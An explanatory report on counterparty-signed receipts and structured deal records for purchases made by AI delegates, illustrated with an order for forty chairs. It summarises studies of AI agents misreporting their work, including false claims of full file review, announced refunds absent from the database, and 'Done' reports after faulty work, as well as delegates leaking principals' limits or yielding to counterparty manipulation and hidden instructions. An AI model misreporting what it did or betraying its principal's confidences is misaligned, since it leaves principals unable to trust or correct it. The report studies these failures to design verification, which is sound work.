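# Counterparty-signed receipts and machine-readable deal records for transactions made by AI agents

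## Why a principal needs more than the delegate's report

A deal record is a structured, machine-readable statement of the terms two sides have agreed to. A receipt is a signed statement that something happened, such as an acceptance, a payment or a delivery. Businesses have long exchanged paper versions of both. They have a new use now that AI agents negotiate and buy for people, because a person usually learns what their agent agreed to from the agent itself.

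The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The agent is the *delegate*, and the other side of the deal, whether a person, a company or its agent, is the *counterparty*. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the arrangement as two separate conversations. The principal first briefs the delegate in a conversation the counterparty cannot see. The delegate then bargains with the counterparty, often without the principal looking at that conversation. Products already work this way. Pine AI, where Li works, disputes bills by telephone for its users, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices. These products involve another party, the *operator*, which is the company that runs the delegate and its software and may have no other connection to the principal.

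### An order for forty chairs

Suppose a small company asks its delegate to buy 40 office chairs. The delegate bargains in a chat with a supplier's agent, then reports to the company, "$3,400, delivery 14 May, free returns."

| Matter | What the two agents settled or promised | What the company hears |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 chairs at $85, or $3,400 | $3,400 |
| Delivery | 14 May | 14 May |
| Returns | 15% restocking fee, up to $510 | Free returns |
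| Maintenance plan | $30 a month for 12 months, or $360 | Nothing |
| Assembly | Free, by a promise of the supplier's agent in the chat | Nothing |
| Further orders | The delegate said the buyer would order 40 more in autumn | Nothing |

The price and the date are right. But the company will owe an unexpected $510 if it returns all the chairs, and it will pay $360 over the year for a plan it doesn't know about. It may also pay someone to assemble chairs that the supplier offered to assemble for free. In autumn, the supplier may expect an order that nobody at the company knows about. The assembly and the autumn order are *side promises*, commitments made during the negotiation but missing from the deal record, so even a perfect copy of the order form would not include them.

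This report could result from a simple mistake. The delegate might have seen "free returns" on a banner on the supplier's website and never opened the terms of sale. Shopping agents often make mistakes. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test by Visa in which they failed nearly half the time.

The supplier's agent could also have steered the delegate, for instance by insisting that the fee never applies in practice. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget to the other side of a rental negotiation, and it changed its financial advice after reading fabricated endorsements and cues of urgency. Li and Shi describe a hypothetical used-car sale in which the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price. The seller's delegate reveals the secret minimum of $12,000, and one message later it agrees to $11,500. A counterparty that can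 influence a delegate's price this easily can presumably also influence what the delegate reports to its principal.

The delegate may also serve someone else's interests. An operator that earns a commission on maintenance plans has a reason to keep them out of the summary. None of the experiments described below included an operator with a stake in the sale, so their figures do not cover this case. The company reads the same one-line report whatever the cause.

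### How delegates behave, and how they report

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested negotiating agents against duties that a human agent owes a principal under American agency law. The benchmark has 252 situations in 18 everyday domains, such as hospital bills, rent renewals and second-hand sales. Each situation is paired with seven counterparty tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The tactics include cooperation, lowball offers, false deadlines and instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages.

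In one scenario, a man called Ethan has a hospital bill of $5,450. His delegate may settle for $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him about anything between that and $3,600, and must never agree to more. It must also not mention his inheritance. The principal's answers and the counterparty's concessions follow fixed rules, so every model faces the same opponent. If the delegate discloses Ethan's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and stays there.

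Liu ran 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the 1,435 scenarios set aside for testing. The models reached 13,755 agreements and breached at least one of three duties in 48% of them. A delegate breached *loyalty* if it accepted terms worse than the principal's limit. It breached *authority* if it closed a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval, and *confidentiality* if it revealed private facts, bargaining weaknesses or the limit itself. The share of agreements with a breach ranged from 18% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B to 96% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. Most of the scenarios could be completed without a breach, since a simple rule-based program got the right outcome with no breaches in 92% of them.

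A deal record would expose only some of these breaches, because the agreed terms show an excessive price but not whether the delegate disclosed the principal's limit in the chat. Depending on the model, delegates disclosed the limit in 2–80% of episodes but accepted terms worse than it in only 1–26%. A software guard that Liu tested on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a similar limitation. It blocked unauthorised binding steps and cut authority breaches from 12% of episodes to 2%, but it did not inspect messages, and confidentiality breaches still occurred in more than half of episodes.

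Liu also measures how often a delegate misstates an offer to its own principal, by counting the episodes in which it asks the principal to approve an amount that the counterparty has not offered. This happened in 0–27% of episodes, depending on the model, and in at most 7% for every model except gpt-oss-20b, which also had unusual trouble producing valid replies. The figure is not a rate of false reporting, because it includes some requests to approve a counter-proposal, which may be honest, and Liu does not score it as a breach. It also concerns only offers still under negotiation. The benchmark does not measure what a delegate tells its principal after the deal has closed, which is when the chair buyer hears "free returns". The models were fairly small, with at most 120 billion parameters, and ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so the strongest commercial models could do much better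 or fail differently.

The evidence on false accounts of finished work comes from other tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread, even though a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as touched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The chair report has both faults, since it makes a false statement about returns and does not mention the maintenance plan.

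Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, against 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. More capable models were no more likely to disclose incomplete work. One explanation the researchers offer, but did not test, is that training rewards the appearance of completion, since a rater who sees only the final message may prefer a confident summary to one that admits a gap. They built the scenarios to demand thorough reading, so the rates can't be assumed to apply to shopping. But a delegate that must read a supplier's terms before ordering has a similar task on a smaller scale.

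In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations for cases where the agent announced a refund, return or booking change that the company's database did not show. There were 616 such cases among 1,730 failed conversations. These agents act for the seller. In the chair example, the supplier's agent can likewise promise free assembly in the chat while the supplier's own system has no record of it.

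False claims made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the results independently. Advani declines to call this cause and effect, because telecom was the only such domain, had just 15 cases, and differed from the others in other ways. Still, one would expect this pattern if a check outside the agent's control reduces false claims. Having a second AI read the conversation was a poor substitute. No AI judge scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, apparently because the judges took confident closing language as a sign that the work was done.

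Other studies also found that agents misreport their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 false claims, 69.3% of the total, overstated how far a task had succeeded. One agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of the failures users described involved an agent misstating what it had done. These studies don't measure how often a delegate misreports a completed purchase, but they give a principal reason not to rely on the delegate's report alone.

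### What people saw in Project Deal

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 employees in December 2025, gave each a $100 budget, and let Claude agents buy and sell belongings on their behalf for a week on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agents never checked back with the employees for approval, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend outside the experiment. In the run that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

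The agents kept only brief records of these deals. At the end of a negotiation, they would "draw up the deal and confirm the trade" in the channel, and one example ends with the label deal_20251202_rowan_gabby, which gives a date and two names. Anthropic's account describes no signature by either side. The experiment could do without signatures because it had two safeguards that a chair buyer and an unknown supplier lack: a single company ran all the agents and the channel, and colleagues met afterward to swap the goods in person.

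Participants had more to go on than their delegate's word, but they were still poor judges of how well their agents had served them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, left two of them visible on Slack without disclosing which one was real, and showed people their results from all four in a survey afterwards. In two of the versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did, but people rated deals by the two models as equally fair. An accurate record of the $38 sale would not have shown the seller that the bicycle could sell for $65. In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their people's tastes. A record of terms would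 not fix that either.

### Fingerprints and signatures

Suppose the supplier sends the company its own file of the chair order. The company has to know that the file really came from the supplier and that nobody altered it on the way.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters and always produces the same string for the same file. If someone changes the restocking fee from 15% to 0%, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same string. The company and the supplier could each hash their copy of the order and compare the strings by telephone to check whether the files are identical.

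Two files can state the same terms without being identical, and then their hashes differ. For example, the supplier's system might write `{"quantity":40,"unit_price":85}` where the company's writes `{"unit_price": 85.00, "quantity": 40}`. A *canonical form* is one fixed way of writing out the data, such as with the fields in alphabetical order, no spaces, and prices in whole cents. Both systems then produce `{"quantity":40,"unit_price_cents":8500}`, and the hashes match.

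A hash does not show who made the file, so the supplier adds a *digital signature*. The supplier's software computes the signature from the order and a secret key that only the supplier holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the delegate later changes 15% to 0%, the check fails, and the delegate cannot make a new valid signature without the secret key.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, combines such parts in a receipt for each action that an agent takes through a software tool, such as searching a mailbox. The receipt holds a SHA-256 hash of the request in canonical form, a hash of the result, the time, and a keyed mark called an HMAC. The AI model has no access to the key, which the surrounding software holds, so it cannot forge a receipt for a search that never took place. But the same secret is used to make and check an HMAC, so anyone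 who can check a receipt could also have made it. A chair buyer who relied on a receipt from the operator would still be trusting the operator.

Basu's receipt also shows that a signature protects only the data that goes into it. The receipt has a field for the number of results, and Basu says nobody can change that number unnoticed. But the formula for the mark leaves the field out, so a changed number would pass the signature check, and only a comparison with the original result would reveal the change. Similarly, if a signed chair order left the restocking fee to an unsigned web page, someone could change the fee and the order would still pass the signature check.

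A record of the chair order might answer these questions for the company:

- Who agreed? The key behind the signature has to belong to the supplier, and to someone entitled to sell on its behalf.
- To what? The 15% fee and the $360 plan have to appear in the signed terms, along with the price and the date.
- When? A record made on the day of the deal is worth more than one made after a dispute over returns has begun.
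- With what authority? The delegate's *mandate*, a signed statement of what it may buy or pay, might cover $3,400 for chairs and say nothing about a year of maintenance.
- Did the two sides agree anything else? Free assembly and the autumn order belong here, and a valid signature on the order form is no evidence about either.

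## Deal records that a machine can read

A deal record holds only the final terms agreed by the chair buyer and the supplier, each in a named field, so software on either side can look up the restocking fee directly. A transcript of the chat contains every message, including offers that one side later withdrew, so a reader has to work out which terms survived. The delegate's report is a summary of what the delegate chose to include. A prose contract sets out the final terms, but a program has to find the restocking fee among the sentences and interpret it.

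### The chair order as a record

The order might look like this in JSON, a common text format that pairs each field's name with a value:

```json
{
  "schema": "goods-order-1",
  "order_id": "2041",
  "agreed_on": "2027-04-20",
  "buyer": "buyer.example",
  "seller": "supplier.example",
  "goods": [{"item": "office chair K2", "quantity": 40,
             "unit_price_cents": 8500}],
  "currency": "USD",
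  "total_cents": 340000,
  "delivery": "2027-05-14",
  "returns": {"restocking_fee_percent": 15},
  "recurring_charges": [{"item": "maintenance plan",
                         "monthly_cents": 3000, "months": 12}],
  "governing_text": "sha256:5d0c..."
}
```

The `schema` field names the published list of fields and definitions that both sides follow. The next four fields identify the order, its date and the parties. The goods entry includes a model number, because "office chair" alone would let the supplier send any office chair. The maintenance plan has its own entry under recurring charges, with the number of payments, so a program can calculate its full cost. The last field holds a hash (shortened here) of the supplier's terms of sale, which lets the supplier keep those terms in legal prose while the order identifies one exact version of them.

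With this record, the company's software could catch the restocking fee and the maintenance plan, but not the two side promises.

Software can also check a record against its schema, for instance to confirm that every required field is present and that the quantity is a number. That check is fairly weak, because an order for 40 chairs at $85 each with a total of $3,000 would pass even though the total should be $3,400. Musse's *A202 MCP Server* describes a format for deals between companies, and the format's test program also applies rules that a schema can't express.

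The two computers can confirm that they hold the same terms by hashing their copies in canonical form and comparing the hashes. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman in 2020, sets out precise rules for such a form. The rules do not convert dollars into cents, so both sides also need the same schema. If a program along the way reorders the fields and nobody restores the canonical form, the check fails even though no term has changed. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* warns that this looks exactly like tampering to the recipient.

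Each side also has to hash the data its own system will act on. Suppose the delegate adds a field for free assembly, and the supplier's order software discards fields it doesn't recognise. If the supplier hashes the file as it arrived, the hashes match, but the warehouse never learns about the assembly. If the supplier instead hashes a record rebuilt from its own database, the hashes differ, which reveals the missing field.

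### Purchase orders, trade confirmations and the Ricardian contract

Companies have exchanged structured orders for decades. In electronic data interchange, the buyer's computer sends a purchase order as a coded message, and the seller's computer replies with an acknowledgement that accepts the order, rejects it or proposes changes. Banks use a stricter procedure for many foreign exchange trades. Each bank sends a confirmation based on its own records, and matching software compares the two field by field. This can reveal a misunderstanding that a bank might overlook if it only had to approve the other's version. Both systems require the parties to set up codes and procedures in advance, which a chair buyer and an unfamiliar supplier have probably not done.

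Some terms are too complicated to record as fields. In *Why the Ricardian Contract Came About*, Ian Grigg recalls meeting this problem in 1995, when he needed to represent bonds that people could trade over the internet. His *The Ricardian Contract* gives the example of a clause that lets bondholders demand early repayment after events such as hostile and friendly takeovers, recapitalisations, share repurchases and large distributions of assets. Each event needs its own legal wording, and Grigg saw no reason to think the list was complete.

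Grigg's solution, developed with Gary Howland, was a single text file that people can read as a contract and programs can search for values such as the currency. The bond's issuer signs the file, and every payment record includes the file's hash. If the issuer later altered the contract, customers' payment records would still point to the original. This helps protect customers from what Grigg calls "frog-boiling", in which the stronger party gradually rewrites a contract.

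The `governing_text` field in the chair order works the same way, so the supplier cannot quietly raise the restocking fee in its terms of sale after the deal. But Grigg designed his contract for standard, non-negotiable terms that an issuer offers to everyone. Only the issuer signs, so the file is no evidence that a particular customer agreed to anything. Grigg also used the hash function SHA-1, which is no longer safe for this purpose because researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

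### Formats designed for agents

Several developers have recently published formats for deals between agents. They differ mainly in how much of the deal goes into fields rather than prose.

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a contract for work that one agent buys from another, such as writing code or converting data. The contract is a record with fields for the parties, deadline, price, verification method, liability and dispute period, and both sides sign its canonical form. A separate file describes the work, and the record contains the file's hash. Since nobody can recover a file from its hash, each party must check the file against the hash before signing and keep a copy at least until the contract is final.

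The file contains a plain-language description of the job and an acceptance test. If the two conflict, the test governs. For example, if the description specifies an up-to-date customer list but the test checks only for duplicates, a list of obsolete addresses without duplicates would pass, and the seller would keep the payment. Sharma reasons that sellers should base their prices on the test, since it determines payment. The rule settles which text counts, but the buyer bears the loss if the test is badly written. PACT also discourages free-form negotiation between unattended agents and uses sealed bids instead. If the company bought its chairs this way, the supplier's agent would have no chat in which to promise free assembly.

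Concordia Protocol is software for agents that haggle. Each offer and counter-offer is a signed message with fields for the item, price, delivery and other terms. A message can also include a free-text "reasoning" field, where an agent could make a promise that isn't included in the accepted terms.

JACS's *Multi-Agent Agreements* puts less of the deal into structured fields. Its agreement document has fields for the parties, their roles and the required signatures, but the terms are in prose. In its example, an agent "may issue a refund up to $25 for order 123" once another agent approves. Software can confirm that everyone signed the same sentence, and the agreement can include a hash of the transcript. But a program would have to interpret the sentence to enforce the $25 limit.

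The privacy standard IEEE 7012, known as MyTerms, avoids the need to convert a conversation into data fields. A person's software proposes one or more standard agreements from a public roster kept by a neutral body, and a website accepts one or declines. Neither side can edit the terms, and both keep matching records. *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) gives the technical details. For example, the code SD-BASE stands for an agreement that lets a site use personal data only to deliver its service, while SD-BASE-A also allows analytics. A JSON file lists the permitted and prohibited uses and links to the full text at a web address that contains the text's hash.

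Because nobody writes new terms, no model can omit one when writing the record. But a fixed roster doesn't suit a purchase where the parties negotiate the price and extras. Curtis also allows a basic level at which the person ticks a box and trusts the site to store the choice honestly, without a cryptographic signature. For the canonical form, Curtis adopts the scheme by Rundgren and colleagues but adds a rule that sorts lists, which the original scheme leaves in their existing order. A program that followed only the original could therefore compute a different hash for the same agreement.

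IEEE 7012 is a published standard, but most of this work is at an early stage. Sharma's and Curtis's documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and which lapse after six months unless the author renews them. Sharma's expires on 28 January 2027, and the May version of Curtis's was set to expire on 21 November 2026. Concordia Protocol *v0.5.0* came out in May 2026, while Musse describes A202 as a set of working documents with no release yet.

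Another format, A2CN, covers offers, mandates and transaction records for company purchasing. Tech & Business' *New Protocol Enables AI Agents to Negotiate Commercial Deals Autonomously* reports that A2CN's sample software passes 202 tests. The savings of tens of millions of dollars mentioned in the article come from existing purchasing products, not from A2CN. For all these formats, the public evidence consists mostly of specifications, sample code and tests. Accounts of real purchases would be better evidence of how well the formats work.

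### Agreements that software failed to notice

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) compared free-form negotiation with structured offers. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent earned two points for each unit of A and one for each unit of B, and the other had the opposite preferences. Together they earned 400 points if each took all of the good it preferred, but only 300 if they split both goods evenly.

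The agents wrote free text in one condition and exchanged JSON messages with required fields in another. A third condition added a program that checked each message against the rules of the negotiation and returned invalid ones to the sender. The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Their software recorded an agreement in 27 of 30 free-text trials for Llama 3.1 and 28 of 30 for Scout, and in every trial with JSON.

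The researchers then read the three conversations in which Llama 3.1 had apparently failed and found that two contained real agreements. In one, an agent confirmed a split of 60 units of A and 40 of B but never wrote the word ACCEPT, which the parser (the program that extracted the outcome) required. In the other, the agent wrote ACCEPT on the same line as the split, but the parser only recognized it on a line of its own. In the third, the agent mistakenly attached ACCEPT to its own counter-proposal, so that failure was real. The true success rate was therefore about 29 in 30, whereas an earlier parser with more bugs had produced a figure of 70%.

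The agents had almost no trouble agreeing in free text, and most of the apparent gap came from the software that read their conversations. A company that used similar software to monitor its own agent might not learn that the agent had ordered chairs until the supplier had packed them.

In the audit, Albayaydh and Zhao read only the conversations that the parser had marked as failures, so they could not find trials wrongly counted as successes because the parser had recorded the wrong split or a deal nobody made. The parser did make a related error in their auction experiment, where it took the first number in a model's reply as its bid instead of the last. Until they fixed the bug, Scout appeared to bid less truthfully than it did.

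Structure made less difference to the quality of the deals. In trials that ended in agreement, Llama 3.1 averaged 75% of the best possible total with free text, 76% with JSON and 78% with JSON and rule checks. An even split would also have earned 75%. Scout improved more, from 76% to about 83% in both JSON conditions. The rule checker made results more consistent, but it inspects only the fields, so it would not detect an agent that used misleading arguments to obtain a valid but poor offer.

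### Contracts as JSON or as conversation

The negotiation experiment ended once the agents had agreed. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) also tested how agents behave after agreeing, using a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they often need each other's help. Only players who reach the goal score, earning 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip. In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's moves and can break those promises.

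In some games the players could first negotiate a binding contract over particular squares. For the JSON version, a separate model, Qwen-3-235B, turned their conversation into a list of squares with the payer, recipient and chip colour for each. Both players saw the list and had to accept it. The game then made the payments automatically, and a player who had too few chips to pay scored zero. In the other version, which had no list, the same model reread the whole negotiation before each move and judged whether the agreement covered that move.

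Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On the 20 boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with a JSON contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a contract left as conversation. The results for all 80 boards vary by model:

| Model | No contract | JSON contract | Contract left as conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 76% | 55% |
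| Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama Maverick | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| Llama Scout | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44% | 80% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 68% | 29% |
| Average | 60% | 79% | 57% |

The figures are the share of games in which both players reached the goal. Nearly all the benefit of JSON came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which did worst without a contract. The other three models already finished most games, and JSON changed their results by at most four percentage points. The averages ranked in the same order in a variant where players swapped chips directly, at 71% for JSON, 65% for no contract and 53% for conversation.

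The judge rarely misread the conversations when it approved moves. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among the 1,155 approved moves, and each time the judge had confused a square with a nearby one. This count doesn't include moves that the judge may have wrongly refused. The two kinds of contract also covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game.

The difference arose after the players had agreed on a contract. On the boards where neither player could finish alone, each needed two chips from the other. A typical contract did not quite cover this, so the players had to arrange further help. They proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game with a JSON contract and 1.4 with a conversational one. When players declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time if it was conversational and 74% if it was in JSON. The researchers think the conversational contract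 made players rely too heavily on what they had already agreed. Perhaps a short list also makes it easier to see which squares are missing, although the experiment did not test this. Similarly, a careful buyer may ask about assembly if the order form has no entry for it.

Contracts were more reliable in the game than they would be in a chair purchase, because the game's software enforced both versions, whereas a supplier can sign a record and still deliver late. Most of the results also come from a single game per board and contract type, with models that are no longer the strongest available.

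### Terms that fields handle badly

The schema for the chair order has no field for free assembly. Its designer could add one, but Grigg's takeover clause suggests that no list of fields will ever be complete. A practical compromise is a field called `other_terms` that holds ordinary sentences, such as "The supplier will assemble all 40 chairs on arrival at no charge." The hash covers this field too, so neither side can change it unnoticed. A program may not be able to interpret the sentence reliably, but it can flag that there are further terms and show them to a person. The schema could also make the field compulsory, so agents must write "none" if they have no further terms. Whether writing "none" would cancel an earlier promise is a legal question.

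The `delivery` field has a different weakness, which is that its date is ambiguous. The supplier might take 14 May as the day the chairs leave its warehouse, while the company expects them to arrive that day. Both computers hold the same characters, so the hashes match and both signatures would be valid, but the company would not have its chairs on 14 May. A field called `arrives_by`, with an address and a time zone, would be clearer. International traders have long used the Incoterms, a set of standard delivery terms, to avoid this ambiguity. Under FCA, the seller can deliver by handing the goods to the buyer's carrier, while under DAP it delivers them at the destination.

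Even "US dollar" can be ambiguous. Grigg points out that it had three standard currency codes, for cash, same-day and next-day funds. Precise definitions help only if they stay fixed, so the record should include a hash of the schema as well as its name. Otherwise the schema's publisher could change what `delivery` means after the deal without changing the text of the order.

A model that turns a conversation into fields can also drop a term. Concordia Protocol's documentation appears to contain an example. A seller offers a Canon camera in like-new condition with a shutter count (a measure of use) of about 15,000. After the two agents bargain over price and delivery, the accepted terms list the camera, a price of $2,050 and shipping, but not the condition or shutter count. The developer may have shortened the example, or may intend terms from the opening offer to carry over unless someone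 changes them. The earlier signed messages would still contain the missing details, but a program that read only the accepted terms could not detect that a worn-out camera breached the deal.

Asking both agents to accept the finished record, as in CT-Bench, helps only if the side that loses from an omission notices it. If a model dropped the maintenance plan from the chair order, the supplier's agent would probably object, because the supplier would lose $360. But it would have little reason to object if the model dropped the free assembly. The company would then depend on its delegate to notice, and the delegate may be the one that dropped the term. Wyse and colleagues counted the judge's errors in ruling on moves but not in writing the JSON lists, so their results don't show how common such omissions are.

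The banks' procedure suggests a better check. The company and the supplier could each have a separate model compile a record from the same chat, then compare the two records field by field before anyone signs. If only one record mentioned assembly, someone would have to resolve the difference. The two models could still miss the same promise, especially if they were copies of each other. Harmless differences in wording would also cause some false alarms.

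## What the other side's signature proves

Suppose the company and the supplier have compared their records of the chair order, found no differences and signed. In June the company returns ten chairs. The supplier deducts 25% and denies that it agreed to 15%. The company can produce an order that contains the 15% fee and the supplier's signature, so the supplier has to explain how its key came to sign it.

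Security engineers call this protection *non-repudiation*. In its classical meaning, given in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026), someone who sent or received a message can't deny it afterwards. A chair buyer also wants to know whether the supplier accepted the terms and whether the statements in the record are true.

| Claim | On the chair order | Evidence for it |
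|---|---|---|
| Sent | The order came from the supplier | The supplier's signature on the order |
| Received | The order reached the supplier | A signed acknowledgement with the order's hash |
| Accepted | The supplier agreed to these terms | The supplier's signature on the terms and on words of acceptance |
| True | 40 chairs arrived on 14 May | Someone who counted the chairs |

A signature shows only that someone with the key signed the file. The supplier could have signed an order in April and sent it in June, or prepared it for a different customer. The signed data should therefore include the recipient's name, the time and a number that the signer uses only once.

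Good evidence of receipt has to come from the recipient. In *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (1985), Even, Goldreich and Lempel point out that an ordinary certified mail receipt shows that an envelope arrived but not what was in it. A digital acknowledgement avoids this problem by including the hash of the order. Companies that trade electronically have long used signed receipts, but Mih notes in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (2026) that these cover only the transmission, not what the recipient did next. For example, the supplier could acknowledge the chair order and reject it an hour later.

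The words the supplier signed determine whether it accepted the deal. The chair record has an `agreed_on` date, which implies acceptance. Without that field, the same terms, validly signed, could be a quotation that the supplier was free to withdraw.

A signed statement can be false. For example, the supplier's software can sign a delivery note for 40 chairs when the van held only 36. The signed note would still be useful to the company because it would prove that the supplier made the false statement.

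### Who signs, and who could forge

Basu's receipts come from the software around the delegate. That software compares the model's statements with the receipts. In a test on 1,800 constructed responses, it caught 91% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the error-free responses. Its best result was on claims about tool calls that never took place, where it caught 94.2%. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

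This check would catch a delegate that claimed to have read the supplier's terms of sale without opening them, but it would not help if the delegate accurately reported a misleading "free returns" banner, because the receipt would match the banner. Basu states that the system does not cover threats from tools that return wrong data. The operator also controls the secret key, so an operator that earns commission on maintenance plans could produce any receipts it wanted, as could anyone who stole the key.

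In Farley (2026), *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, the signer is a gateway, a program between an agent and its tools that checks each request against a policy. The gateway signs receipts digitally, so the company could check a receipt without being able to forge one. The main type of receipt records the tool's name, the time and whether the gateway allowed the request. To protect privacy, Farley forbids including the details of the request. A receipt for a tool called `place_order` would show that the delegate had permission to order something, but not what it ordered or whether the order went through.

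Farley also defines a spending receipt with an amount, a currency and an optional category. It might show that the gateway approved $3,400 for furniture, but it has no field for a restocking fee. Whoever runs the gateway can forge all of these receipts, and for a chair buyer that is probably the operator. Farley objects to ordinary logs because their operator can quietly change them. Signing receipts stops outsiders from making such changes, but an operator that holds the key can still sign a false receipt.

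xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, allows for two signatures. The agent that used a tool always signs, and the "caller" can sign the same record. It would be easy to take these for the buyer and the seller, but the caller is the party that delegated the work. In the chair order, the delegate is the agent and the company is the caller, while the supplier's ordering system is merely the tool and signs nothing. Both signatures come from the buyer's side.

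An agent can fabricate a receipt that carries only its own signature. It needs the caller's cooperation or access to the caller's key to fabricate one that carries both signatures. xkumakichi warns that the two signatures don't represent two independent observers if the same operator controls both keys. This could easily happen at a small company whose operator runs the delegate and signs for the company. Even an independent caller may not have seen the result. Its signature means only that it accepts the record as an account of work it delegated.

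If the supplier signs the order instead, neither the delegate nor the operator can alter it unnoticed. But the supplier could invent and sign an order for 400 chairs, so it needs the company's signature to show that the company really ordered them. With both signatures required, a forger would need both keys, though the two key holders could still forge an order together.

### From a valid signature to a binding promise

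The company can conclude from the supplier's signature that the supplier agreed to the terms, whatever the delegate reports, if four conditions hold: the supplier saw the terms before signing, the signing key belongs to the supplier, the delegate does not hold that key, and the agent that used it had authority to sell.

The supplier may have signed without checking the terms. Its software might sign every file that arrives in the right format, or sign a hash without ever receiving the file. xkumakichi writes that a caller who signs this way "adds attribution but no verification", and the same is true of a supplier. Courts generally hold a business to what it signs, whether or not anyone read it, though there are exceptions, such as when the other side knew about a mistake and took advantage of it. But a legal claim does little for a company that needs its chairs assembled on 14 May if the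 warehouse never received the instruction. It is safer for the supplier's ordering system to write the record from its own data and then sign that.

The delegate might have access to the supplier's key. A small furniture supplier is unlikely to run its own signing software, so it may leave its key with an online marketplace, and the same marketplace may run the buyer's delegate. Keita and Homan face a similar problem with researchers who report their own results, so they require an independent service to hold the key. In xkumakichi's format, the agent sends the record to the caller's software, which returns a signature and never releases the key. If a supplier used the same method, the delegate couldn't copy the key, but it could still submit a misleading record, which the software might sign.

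Keys also get stolen. Farley notes that a theft casts doubt on every receipt signed with the key, including the genuine ones. A supplier that regrets a deal can then claim that a thief signed the receipt. The usual remedy is a timestamp from an independent service, which can show that the signature existed before the theft.

Replacing a key can also make a genuine signature fail a later check. xkumakichi requires software to check signatures against the signer's current keys, so if the supplier changed its key in June and withdrew the old one, a genuine order from April would fail. A buyer that expects to rely on an order for a year should keep a copy of the supplier's public key and evidence that it belonged to the supplier. Mih recommends checking whether the key was valid when an independent log registered the record.

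Anyone can create a key pair and attach the supplier's name to it. The delegate could write a false order with free returns, sign it with a key it had just made, and enclose the matching public key, and the signature check would succeed. Farley added a rule against trusting enclosed keys after a public test of an earlier draft exposed this problem. Farley considers a signature that can be checked only against an enclosed key worse than none, because it gives false assurance.

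The company therefore has to get the supplier's key from somewhere else, such as the supplier's website. Websites prove their identity with TLS certificates, but *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate ties a key to a domain name and does not identify who built the agent or authorised its use. A fraudster could register a similar domain and get a valid certificate for it. Some certificate authorities also check a company's registration papers, and a buyer can telephone the supplier on a number it found independently. Mih's draft requires proof of identity from a source the recipient already trusts, and rules out the common shortcut of accepting whatever key a stranger first presents. Mih acknowledges that the draft relies on a solution to the identity problem but does not provide one.

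Even a genuine key may belong to an agent without authority to sell, such as one the supplier set up only to answer questions about delivery dates. In *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, Okutomi (2026) calls the general problem "context diversion", in which a system accepts valid credentials for a task or delegation they weren't meant for. Okutomi proposes checking that the grant of authority and the proof of the key describe the same interaction. For example, the supplier could sign a mandate that allows its agent to sell up to $10,000 of furniture, and the company's software could check the order against it. Zou and colleagues propose a more detailed credential that identifies an agent's developer, code, operator and setting, but they haven't yet published performance tests.

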